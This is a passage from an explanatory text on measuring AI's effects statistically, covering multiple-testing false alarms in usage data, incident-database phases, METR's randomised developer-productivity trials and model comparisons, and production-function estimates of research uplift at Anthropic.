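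A scan leaves much unexplained. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the variant that passes the test may only sit near the one that matters, which may not affect the nearest gene. People with shared ancestry also share customs and living conditions, which can produce associations unrelated to biology unless researchers adjust for them. The variants found so far account for much less than the 37% estimated from twin studies. Doctors can't work out a treatment from a list of places in the genome, so biologists have to take one place at a time, propose what the variant does and test it in cells or animals.

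### False alarms in AI usage data

Anyone who tracks AI use across many tasks has the same problem. Suppose an analyst tracks 1,000 tasks, compares each one's share of chats this month with last month's, and flags every change that passes the 5% test. If nothing has changed, the test will still flag about 50 tasks. Some of these will probably have a plausible explanation, such as a change in the law that could account for a rise in tax questions. Monthly comparisons would produce about 600 false alarms a year. With the roughly 20,000 tasks that Anthropic uses to sort chats, a single comparison would produce about 1,000.

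Three remedies are available, and they suit different purposes.

Dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by 1,000 when testing 1,000 tasks, as geneticists divide it by a million, nearly eliminates false alarms but misses many real changes. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the share of flagged results that are false. For example, about two of 1,000 unchanged tasks would pass a threshold of 0.002 by chance. If 20 tasks pass, roughly 10% of those flags are false, which may be acceptable for a list of changes to investigate.

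With held-out data, the analyst searches for changes in one half of the users, then tests only the tasks she flagged on the other half. She can look at the first half as often as she likes, as long as she doesn't look at the second until she has written down what she expects to find.

To replicate the finding, the analyst, or preferably someone else, checks whether the change appears again in new data, such as the next month's chats or another company's logs.

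The comparison assumes that 20 of the 1,000 tasks have really changed, each by an amount that the 5% test detects 80% of the time. The last row also assumes that the changes last and that the second dataset is as large as the first.

| Rule for reporting a change | False alarms | Real changes found (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the 5% test once | 49 | 16 |
| Passes a test at 0.05 ÷ 1,000 | almost none | 2 |
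| Passes the 5% test, then passes again in the same direction on new data | 1 | 13 |

Testing again on new data is the best of the three options, and AI companies can often do it because they collect so many chats. An outside researcher who gets one set of totals usually can't, and has to accept either more false alarms or more missed changes.

None of these remedies protects against a wrong explanation. Farr's law held in Liverpool and again in 1854. Likewise, a jump caused by a new classifier would appear in both halves of the users and again the following month.

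Very large samples can also make trivial changes statistically significant. If a task makes up 1.00% of a million chats in June and 1.03% of a million in July, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but few people would act on it. The analyst should decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and report the size of each change with the test result.

### Counting AI incidents

Records of harm from AI are much thinner than usage logs. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. These ranged from fraud with faked videos to crashes of self-driving cars. It's tempting to read a rising count as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous, but the number of reports depends on three things:

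reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that get reported

Suppose people use an AI system a million times in one year. It causes 200 harms, and the press reports 10% of them, so an incident database gains 20 reports. The next year, use doubles, and the press takes more interest and reports 15% of the harms. The system now causes 400 harms, and the database gains 60 reports. The number of reports has tripled, although the rate of harm per use is the same.

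Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, borrow a solution from disease surveillance. Health agencies rarely know exactly how many people are infected, so they announce which phase an epidemic has reached and match their response to it. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident:

| Phase | Meaning |
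|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents settle at a persistently high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls keep them fewer and less severe |
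| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and minor, and controls work |

Regulators might only watch for news of a harm in the first two phases, but would investigate at once if it reached the third or fourth.

The researchers tested whether the database could support such judgments by looking at self-driving cars, a rare case with a better record to check against. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles each year. The researchers corrected 75 incidents from the database for reporting delays, then used fixed rules to assign each month a phase based on the level and trend of incidents. They did the same with California's collision reports.

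The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Allowing for delays in press reporting did not improve agreement much.

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had collisions in every month, so the phases could not match in those 46. In the other 39, they agreed only about 13 times. The two sources also differ in scope. California's reports cover only autonomous testing in that state, while the database includes a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, with a human supervising the car, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The result shows that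 rules applied to news reports alone can't replace mandatory reporting, but a kappa of 0.062 probably makes the database look somewhat worse than it is.

The more serious gap is the missing denominator, a measure of how much the AI is used. In California the number of autonomous miles is known, and from December 2020 to November 2024 the database's monthly incident count was roughly flat while the rate per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, explains the volume of incidents. The decline is weak evidence for that, because if there were no real trend, chance would still produce one at least as strong more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274). Most other kinds of AI have no public equivalent of miles driven, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate.

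For deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people, the researchers had to invent a denominator. They used the number of "stars" that programmers gave to eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave older stars less weight. After adjusting for this and for Google searches, they found a single lasting rise, in March 2022, whereas the raw count of incidents surged only in 2023. The rise survived many changes to their settings, including how quickly older stars lost weight. But stars measure interest among programmers, and one person can make thousands of deepfakes without starring any project.

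They also tested whether policies had reduced deepfake incidents, using a false-discovery correction because they were testing several. They found a large reduction after TikTok's August 2020 policy (p = 0.002 after the correction), but no improvement after later and broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the TikTok result, but something else that happened at about the same time could still explain it. So few incidents were on record in 2020 that a handful fewer could also look like a large fall.

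Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the self-driving reports and picked out three events: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They report that two of the events matched important changes in California's own record that the automatic method had missed. But they already knew the industry's history and had seen the California data. In a fairer test, experts who have not seen the mandatory reports would name the turning points, and their choices would then be compared with those reports.

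People will use these counts in the meantime, even without the number of uses to divide them by. In 2026 the database's blog wrote that deepfake fraud had become a default business model, and four days later the *Guardian* ran a story that attributed the finding to a "study". Laws that make companies report serious incidents should improve the count of harms. Regulators will also need the number of uses, which AI companies already have in their logs.

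### Measuring people's contact with AI

Incident databases start from the harm and work back. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes starting from people's contact with AI and studying how it affects their health, as environmental epidemiologists do with air pollution. It distinguishes personal exposure, which people choose, from ambient exposure, which reaches them whether they choose it or not. Asking a chatbot about a rash is personal exposure. Exposure is ambient when a hospital uses an algorithm to decide who needs extra care, or when a platform's algorithm selects which health advice people see. The paper illustrates the distinction with a nationally representative US survey.

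Surveys work reasonably well for personal exposure, since most people know whether they have used a chatbot. They work less well for ambient exposure, because a patient usually can't say whether software ranked their case, just as Snow's tenants couldn't name their water company. Researchers would have to get information about ambient exposure from the hospitals, insurers and platforms that supply the AI.

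The paper also argues that existing experiments are poorly suited to measuring slow effects across a whole population. An experiment lasting a few weeks might show whether a chatbot gives good advice about a rash, but not whether people see a doctor less often after five years of asking chatbots for advice. And once an algorithm decides what almost everyone sees, few unexposed people are left to compare them with.

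Researchers could look for changes like the Lambeth Company's move, such as when only one of two hospitals serving the same streets starts using AI to prioritise patients. They would need each hospital's results from before the change, because a hospital that adopts AI early may already be better run. Patients can also choose their hospital more freely than Londoners could choose their water company, so the two hospitals' patients may differ. Most rich countries already keep hospital and death records, so much of the work would be recording which AI system, if any, handled each patient's case, as Farr's registrars added the water company in August 1854.

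## Running a randomised trial of AI uplift

An organisation that decides who gets an AI tool can assign it by coin toss, so that the people or tasks with AI and those without it are alike on average. Snow had no such control, so he could compare neighbours only after a water company moved its works.

Most of the work comes before randomisation. Researchers have to choose an estimand, a unit to randomise, a comparison and an outcome, and a poor choice of any of them can spoil an otherwise perfectly run trial.

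### Designing a trial at the consulting firm

Suppose the firm's director wants to know how much time the assistant saves on a client report, and can spare 20 staff for three months.

If the trial is to help decide whether to buy licences, the estimand is the effect of allowing staff to use the assistant, even though they will skip it for some reports.

She could randomise by report, person or team. Suppose she gives the assistant to ten people and withholds it from the other ten, and that the time taken over a report varies between people with a standard deviation of four hours. Chance alone would typically leave the two groups about 1.8 hours apart (4 × √(1/10 + 1/10)), which could easily hide a saving of one hour. If she tosses the coin for each report instead, everyone writes some reports with the assistant and some without, and the differences between people largely cancel out.

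Randomising reports can understate the gain from AI, because someone who learns a better way to structure a report from the assistant may use it in the reports she writes without help. It can also miss delays. If managers check all the reports from one pile, many extra AI-assisted reports would delay both kinds equally, and comparing them would show no difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields, advises researchers to match the unit they randomise to the way effects spread. Here that would mean randomising whole teams, but 20 people in teams of five make only four units, too few to learn much from.

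"Without AI" also needs a definition. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, and found that some comparison groups had only basic internet search while others could consult human experts. People in a comparison group may also cheat by using AI, since a chatbot is much easier to get than an experimental drug. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty and researchers can drop their data. The AI can also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests, so researchers should record the version and keep it constant if they can.

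The outcome should measure the same thing with and without AI. If the director counts finished reports, staff with the assistant might split one long report into two short ones and appear twice as productive. It is safer to list the reports first, toss the coin for each, and then time the work on them, including corrections after a manager's review. The people who grade the reports don't have to know which ones were written with the assistant, although the staff will.

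### The early-2025 trial

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran its first trial on software developers between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on the large open-source projects they were working on, and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

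1. Each developer listed real tasks that they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing bugs. The tasks took two hours on average.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss put each task in the group that allowed AI or the group that banned it. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.
4. The developers did the work, usually while recording their screens, and reported how long it took, including changes that a reviewer asked for.

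The estimand was the percentage change in the average time per task:

S = E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time with AI banned] − 1

If tasks averaged 2 hours without AI and 1.5 hours with it, S would be −25%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
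| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

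The forecasts also helped with the analysis. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but slightly harder tasks had ended up in that group by chance. Because the developers had estimated the difficulty of each task before the coin toss, the researchers could correct for this, which reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large (more than a million lines of code on average), the AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The researchers warned that people starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI, and that better models could speed up even these developers.

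The statistical evidence for a slowdown was also modest. The 95% confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so the result passes the usual 5% test but would fail the stricter 0.5% threshold that the *Principles* recommend for new causal claims. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, modelled the case where the effects of AI vary between studies as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. In that case, repeated trials could give anything from −55% to +193%, and the probability that AI slows people down would be between 66% and 79%.

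The 19% figure is now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has replaced several times since. The gap between the effect developers believed AI had and the effect the trial measured will stay relevant for longer, because it bears on every survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

### The late-2025 repeat

METR started a second trial with the same basic design in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks.

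| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect. But METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, and that the trial couldn't show by how much.

More developers than before were using AI agents, which carry out long programming tasks by themselves, and more said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

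This lowers the estimate. Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six take nine hours each and four take two hours each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 62 | −38% |
| Only the six where AI helps a little | 60 | 54 | −10% |

If four in every ten developers held back the tasks where AI saves the most time and the other six submitted everything, the trial would find a saving of 30% instead of 38%. (Ten developers would submit 84 tasks, which take 840 hours without AI and 588 with it.) The coin toss can't fix this because it only assigns the tasks that developers submit. Recruiting more developers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 30%.

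Developers who refuse to take part make the problem worse, since none of their tasks enter the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Other problems arose after the coin toss. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon the longest tasks in that group, the remaining ones are short, and working without AI looks quicker than it is. Some developers also started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long either had taken.

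METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps most, but in the first trial they were wrong about whether it helped at all. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the published data, offers some support for METR's view. It found that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing tasks and developers gained as much as the best ones observed, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large gain, and calls the figure a rough exercise rather than a best guess.

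### Why a group without AI gets harder to find

As AI improves, people lose more time by working without it. On the task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, a developer who works by hand loses 18 hours, enough to finish nine more tasks like it with AI. If a new model cuts the time with AI to one hour, the developer loses 19 hours, enough for 19 tasks. A trial would have to pay the same person more each year to work without AI, and the people who gain most from AI would be the first to refuse.

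A comparison group recruited later would also differ from one recruited early. People who have worked with AI for three years may be out of practice at working without it, and everyday software increasingly has AI built in. METR's first trial already had to allow search engines, some of which used AI.

Researchers can respond by comparing each new tool with the previous one, but this makes it easy to lose sight of the total change, which one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed called a "boiling frog" problem. If AI makes people 1.3 times as fast each year as they were the year before, every annual trial would show a fairly modest gain, but after five years people would be 3.7 times as fast as when they started.

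The consulting firm still has 60 staff who don't use the assistant. It could ask some of them to write reports from 30 typical client briefs without AI. It would record their hours, have the reports graded and keep the briefs private. In later years it could give the same briefs to similar staff with whatever AI they then use. It needs to collect the results without AI now, before those staff start using the assistant.

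*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes a cheaper version. Researchers would choose a set of tasks, estimate how long each would take a person without AI, and pay engineers to do them with every new model. One example is a simple program for running JavaScript code, which would have taken a person 80 hours in 2022 by the post's estimate. The post also estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, assuming 50 tasks that average an hour each with AI. The weakness is that the times without AI are estimates. If the JavaScript program would really have taken 60 hours, every later result for that task would overstate the speed-up by a third.

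An employer can also get a comparison group without asking anyone to give up AI for good. Companies often introduce new software in stages because they can't give it to everyone at once. If the company picks the order of the teams at random, the teams still waiting can be compared with those that already have the software, until the last team gets it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought researchers made too little use of such roll-outs.

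### Speed gains and value gains

A trial that times a fixed list of tasks can't measure one important effect of AI, which is that people choose different tasks once they have it. METR (2026) separates three quantities that people call uplift:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how much faster people do the work they would have done without AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how much faster they do the work they choose now that they have AI.
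- **Uplift in value** is how much more their work is worth, after they have rearranged their time.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on code changes, and each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work. Daily output goes from four of each to four documents and eight code changes.

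The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6). The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50% (12 ÷ 8). The gain in value lies between the two and depends on how well extra code makes up for a lack of extra documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

When AI speeds up some tasks much more than others, the three figures differ more. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but they would never have spent a week on it.

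The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. The early-2025 developers thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't, so the order can reverse in practice.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and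 they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The gap between speed and value is in the direction METR expected, but the figures are less certain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

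Surveys can replace a trial for some purposes. They are cheap, can run inside companies that would never take AI away from half their staff, and can cover work that nobody would attempt without AI. Surveying the same people every year would also show whether their forecasts come true. But respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. The developers in the first trial had just done nearly half of their tasks without AI, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. Someone who hasn't worked without AI for a year has even less recent experience to compare with.

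### Comparing a newer model with an older one

If few people will work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot of this design. Every participant had the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing AI model) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time.

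Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids much of the trouble in the late-2025 trial. Participants can't hold back tasks, because METR sets the only one. Nobody has to work without AI, so the keenest users have less reason to refuse to take part. Counting only active human time also leaves out the hours when an agent is running and the person is doing something else.

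The 1.8 compares how long people took to reach the same level of performance, so it doesn't mean that the final scripts were 1.8 times as fast. For example, people with Opus 4.6 might cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 after eight hours of work. People with Fable 5 might reach 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, but only get to 36 by the end of the eight hours. The pilot covered a single task with a clear numerical score, which suits AI agents well. The gain might be smaller for choosing what to research or judging whether a result is believable.

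Nor does the comparison reveal how much faster people are with AI than without it. That depends on what the older model was worth on the same task:

| Speed with Opus 4.6, relative to no AI | Speed with Fable 5, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| 0.8 times (AI slows people down) | 1.4 times |
| 1 time (no effect) | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 5.4 times |

The pilot fits all three rows equally well. Researchers could try to fill the gap by multiplying results from a chain of trials, each comparing one model with the one before, back to a trial with no AI. Errors would multiply too, so if three trials each overstated the gain by 20%, the total would be 73% too high. Every trial would also need similar tasks and people, and METR's trials so far have used quite different ones.

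Sometimes an outside event makes a comparison possible. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. The share of proposed code changes that entered a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

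This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's 1.8, because the two studies measured very different things. Around 93% of the developers' changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, the developers who wrote them had accepted 95% into the project themselves, which makes acceptance a weak test of quality. Hua's data also don't include hours worked. A developer who lost Fable 5 might have spent longer on each change, or chosen easier ones, and still had the same share accepted. The two studies also used different older models for comparison, and Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6. The suspension does suggest that a better model made little difference to whether developers' code got accepted, but we still don't know how much time it saved them.

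### Designs and the questions they answer

- **Randomise tasks, with AI allowed or banned:** How much time does AI save on tasks that people are willing to do either way?
- **Randomise people:** What does having AI for all their work do to someone's output, including what they learn from it? METR points out that this design makes it harder to recruit people and needs a larger sample.
- **Randomise teams:** What does AI do to a group's output once the extra checking and the shared tips are included?
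- **Introduce the tool in stages, in random order:** What does AI change in ordinary work over the months before everyone has it?
- **Set a fixed task, with AI or without:** How much faster are people on this task, whether or not they would have chosen it?
- **Repeat fixed tasks that people once did without AI:** How much faster are people with today's AI than similar people were before they had any?
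- **Set a fixed task, with a newer or an older model:** How much does the newer model add for people who already use AI?
- **Follow people who suddenly lose or gain a model:** How does their recorded output change when they didn't choose the timing?
- **Survey people about speed and value:** How much do they believe AI adds, including to work they would not otherwise have done?

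## Estimating uplift from records of output

Few AI companies would take AI away from half of their researchers for a trial, and METR's second trial of developers gave an unreliable signal because many people held back the tasks that AI helps with most. However, software companies keep detailed records of the code their staff write. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer merged (added to the shared codebase) about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

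Consultants who draft twice as many paragraphs aren't necessarily twice as productive. Likewise, to estimate uplift from a count of code, an analyst has to specify how much coding matters to the whole job and what people do with the time they save. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, did this in a note in July 2026. He writes that the conclusion is his own and that some of his colleagues disagree with it.

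### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa estimates "researcher uplift". An uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful to the company as having every researcher do everything, including thinking and meetings, three times as fast. That is worth more than tripling the number of researchers, who would have to coordinate with one another.

1. Kwa divides research into code (q_n) and everything else (q_o), such as planning experiments and discussing results.
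2. He combines the two with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. He starts with the most common one, called Cobb–Douglas: Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β). Y is the value of the research and β is the weight on coding. If researchers divide their time sensibly, β is also the share of their time that they spent coding before AI.
3. He assumes that AI speeds up nothing except coding, so q_o stays the same while q_n grows by a factor of M.
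4. The uplift U is the new output divided by the old. The q_n and q_o terms cancel, which leaves U = M^β.
5. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

For example, a researcher who used to produce four units of code and four of everything else had an output of √(4 × 4) = 4. If they now produce 32 units of code and the same four of everything else, their output is √(32 × 4) ≈ 11.3, which is 2.83 times as much.

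Kwa chose 0.5 for β because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. The estimated uplift depends heavily on this choice. It is 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. His main claim, that uplift at Anthropic is probably above 2, therefore holds only if they spent more than a third of their time coding.

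### Why substitution hardly matters

The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how easily code can replace other work. If σ is near zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. If σ is high, one can easily replace the other. Nobody knows the true value of σ for AI research.

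Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a more general formula that allows any σ. For each value, he worked out how much faster coding must have become for researchers to end up with eight times the code.

| σ | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
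| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 (easy to replace) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers cut back on coding and do more of the rest. If their code still grew eightfold, AI must have made coding 23 times as fast, which frees a lot of hours. If code is a good replacement, researchers code for most of the day, and the same growth requires a speed-up of less than five times. The estimated uplift is nearly 3 in both cases.

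The two effects cancel almost exactly when M is close to e², or about 7.4. For σ near 1, Kwa shows that the change in ln U is roughly β(1−β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1). At M = 8 the bracketed term is only 0.08, so moving σ from 1 to 2 changes the uplift by about 2%. The cancellation is a coincidence and won't last if code output keeps growing. If Anthropic had reported 30 times as much code, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5 for σ = 0.5 and 8.5 for σ = 2.

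The eightfold figure also rules out the most extreme case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions and each initially takes half of researchers' time. Even instant coding would then let them do only twice as much other work, so they would have no use for more than twice the code.

### Wordier code and other assumptions

The estimates so far assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code where a mistake would have serious consequences. When Kwa split code into low-stakes and high-stakes types and assumed a much smaller speed-up for the high-stakes type, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

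AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and their code changes were about 1.83 times as long when they could use it (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). The AI in that trial was much older than Anthropic's current models. Dividing Anthropic's factor of eight by 1.83 gives 4.4, which the simple formula converts to an uplift of 2.1. With the two types of code included, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

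Anthropic could check most of Kwa's assumptions against its own records.

| Assumption | A record that could test it | Uplift from the simple formula if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers used to code for half their time | Calendars and work logs from before AI | 1.9 if they coded for 30% |
| A line of code does as much as it used to | Old and new code written for the same purpose | 2.1 if new code is 1.83 times as long |
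| The extra code is worth having | Which new programs people still run after a few months | 2 if half of all the code is worthless |
| AI speeds up only coding | Timed samples of other work | 3.2 if other work is 1.3 times as fast |
| The average covers the same kind of contributor | The list of people behind the average | Lower if occasional coders have dropped off the list |

Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. They may not, because coding with AI can be fun and people can misjudge whether it saves them time. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Records of how researchers spend their days would not fully settle whether the assumption holds, but they would show whether coding now takes more or less of the day, which would help to estimate σ.

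Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code has increased about 2.7 times rather than eight, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa responds to the point about wordiness by pointing to when the growth happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times by the spring. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so he doubts that wordiness explains much of the later growth. That seems right, but the timing doesn't answer Rush's point about low-value code, since people may write more of it as code becomes easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

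### More code, but not much more software

Kwa's formula applies to a researcher who can spend the hours saved on coding on whatever limits the work. In a company, the limit may be somebody else's time. Suppose a team writes 10 code changes a day and its reviewers can check 12. If AI doubles the team's writing to 20, the team can still release only 12, a 20% rise, while a log of code written would show a 100% rise.

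Economists call the slow step a bottleneck, and the theory predates generative AI. In 1993 Michael Kremer modelled production as a chain of tasks in which a failure at one can ruin the whole product. Bottleneck theory predicts that a gain from AI at one stage will shrink at later stages that still depend on people, and that work will pile up before the slowest stage. This gives researchers a reason to look at reviews and releases as well as code.

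Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, started from this theory. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, task lists and calendars. Jellyfish had already gathered these records for its customers, so Chen and Stratton used the theory to choose which parts to compare.

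Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences, as Snow did with areas that got their water from different companies. They compare firms that had just adopted AI with firms that had not yet done so. The comparison is fair if both groups would have followed similar trends without AI. They argue this is plausible because delays often come from legal checks, security approval and pilots, which have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

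After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, saved changes by 20% and pull requests (changes submitted for review) by 23%. But when Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects the firms completed, they found only small increases that could be due to chance. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Firms might have been taking on bigger tasks, which a count would miss, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change.

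They then looked at code review and found the pile-up that the theory predicts. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is worse than the example of the ten changes, where reviewers keep up their old pace. AI seems to have given reviewers more code to check and more to correct in it.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar pattern with larger numbers. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but they worked on only 50% more projects and made only 30% more releases than developers who did not use it. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. The researchers attribute the gap to the steps in software production that people still do.

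These results are also a rough test of Kwa's formula. Coding activity rose by 180%, to 2.8 times its earlier level, so with β at 0.5 the formula predicts a 67% rise in output. Releases rose by 30%, which would require a β of about 0.25. At that value, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would mean an uplift of about 1.7. With β at 0.5, the formula would also turn Chen and Stratton's 30% into 14%, slightly above the most that their data allow.

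This is a loose test of the formula, because releases vary in size and the formula concerns the value of research, which nobody measured. AI companies may also have found ways around the review bottleneck, for example by having AI do more of the checking. But both studies suggest that 0.5 is too high for ordinary software firms, and anyone who uses it for Anthropic should explain why Anthropic is different.

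### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A records-based estimate can also start with the finished AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

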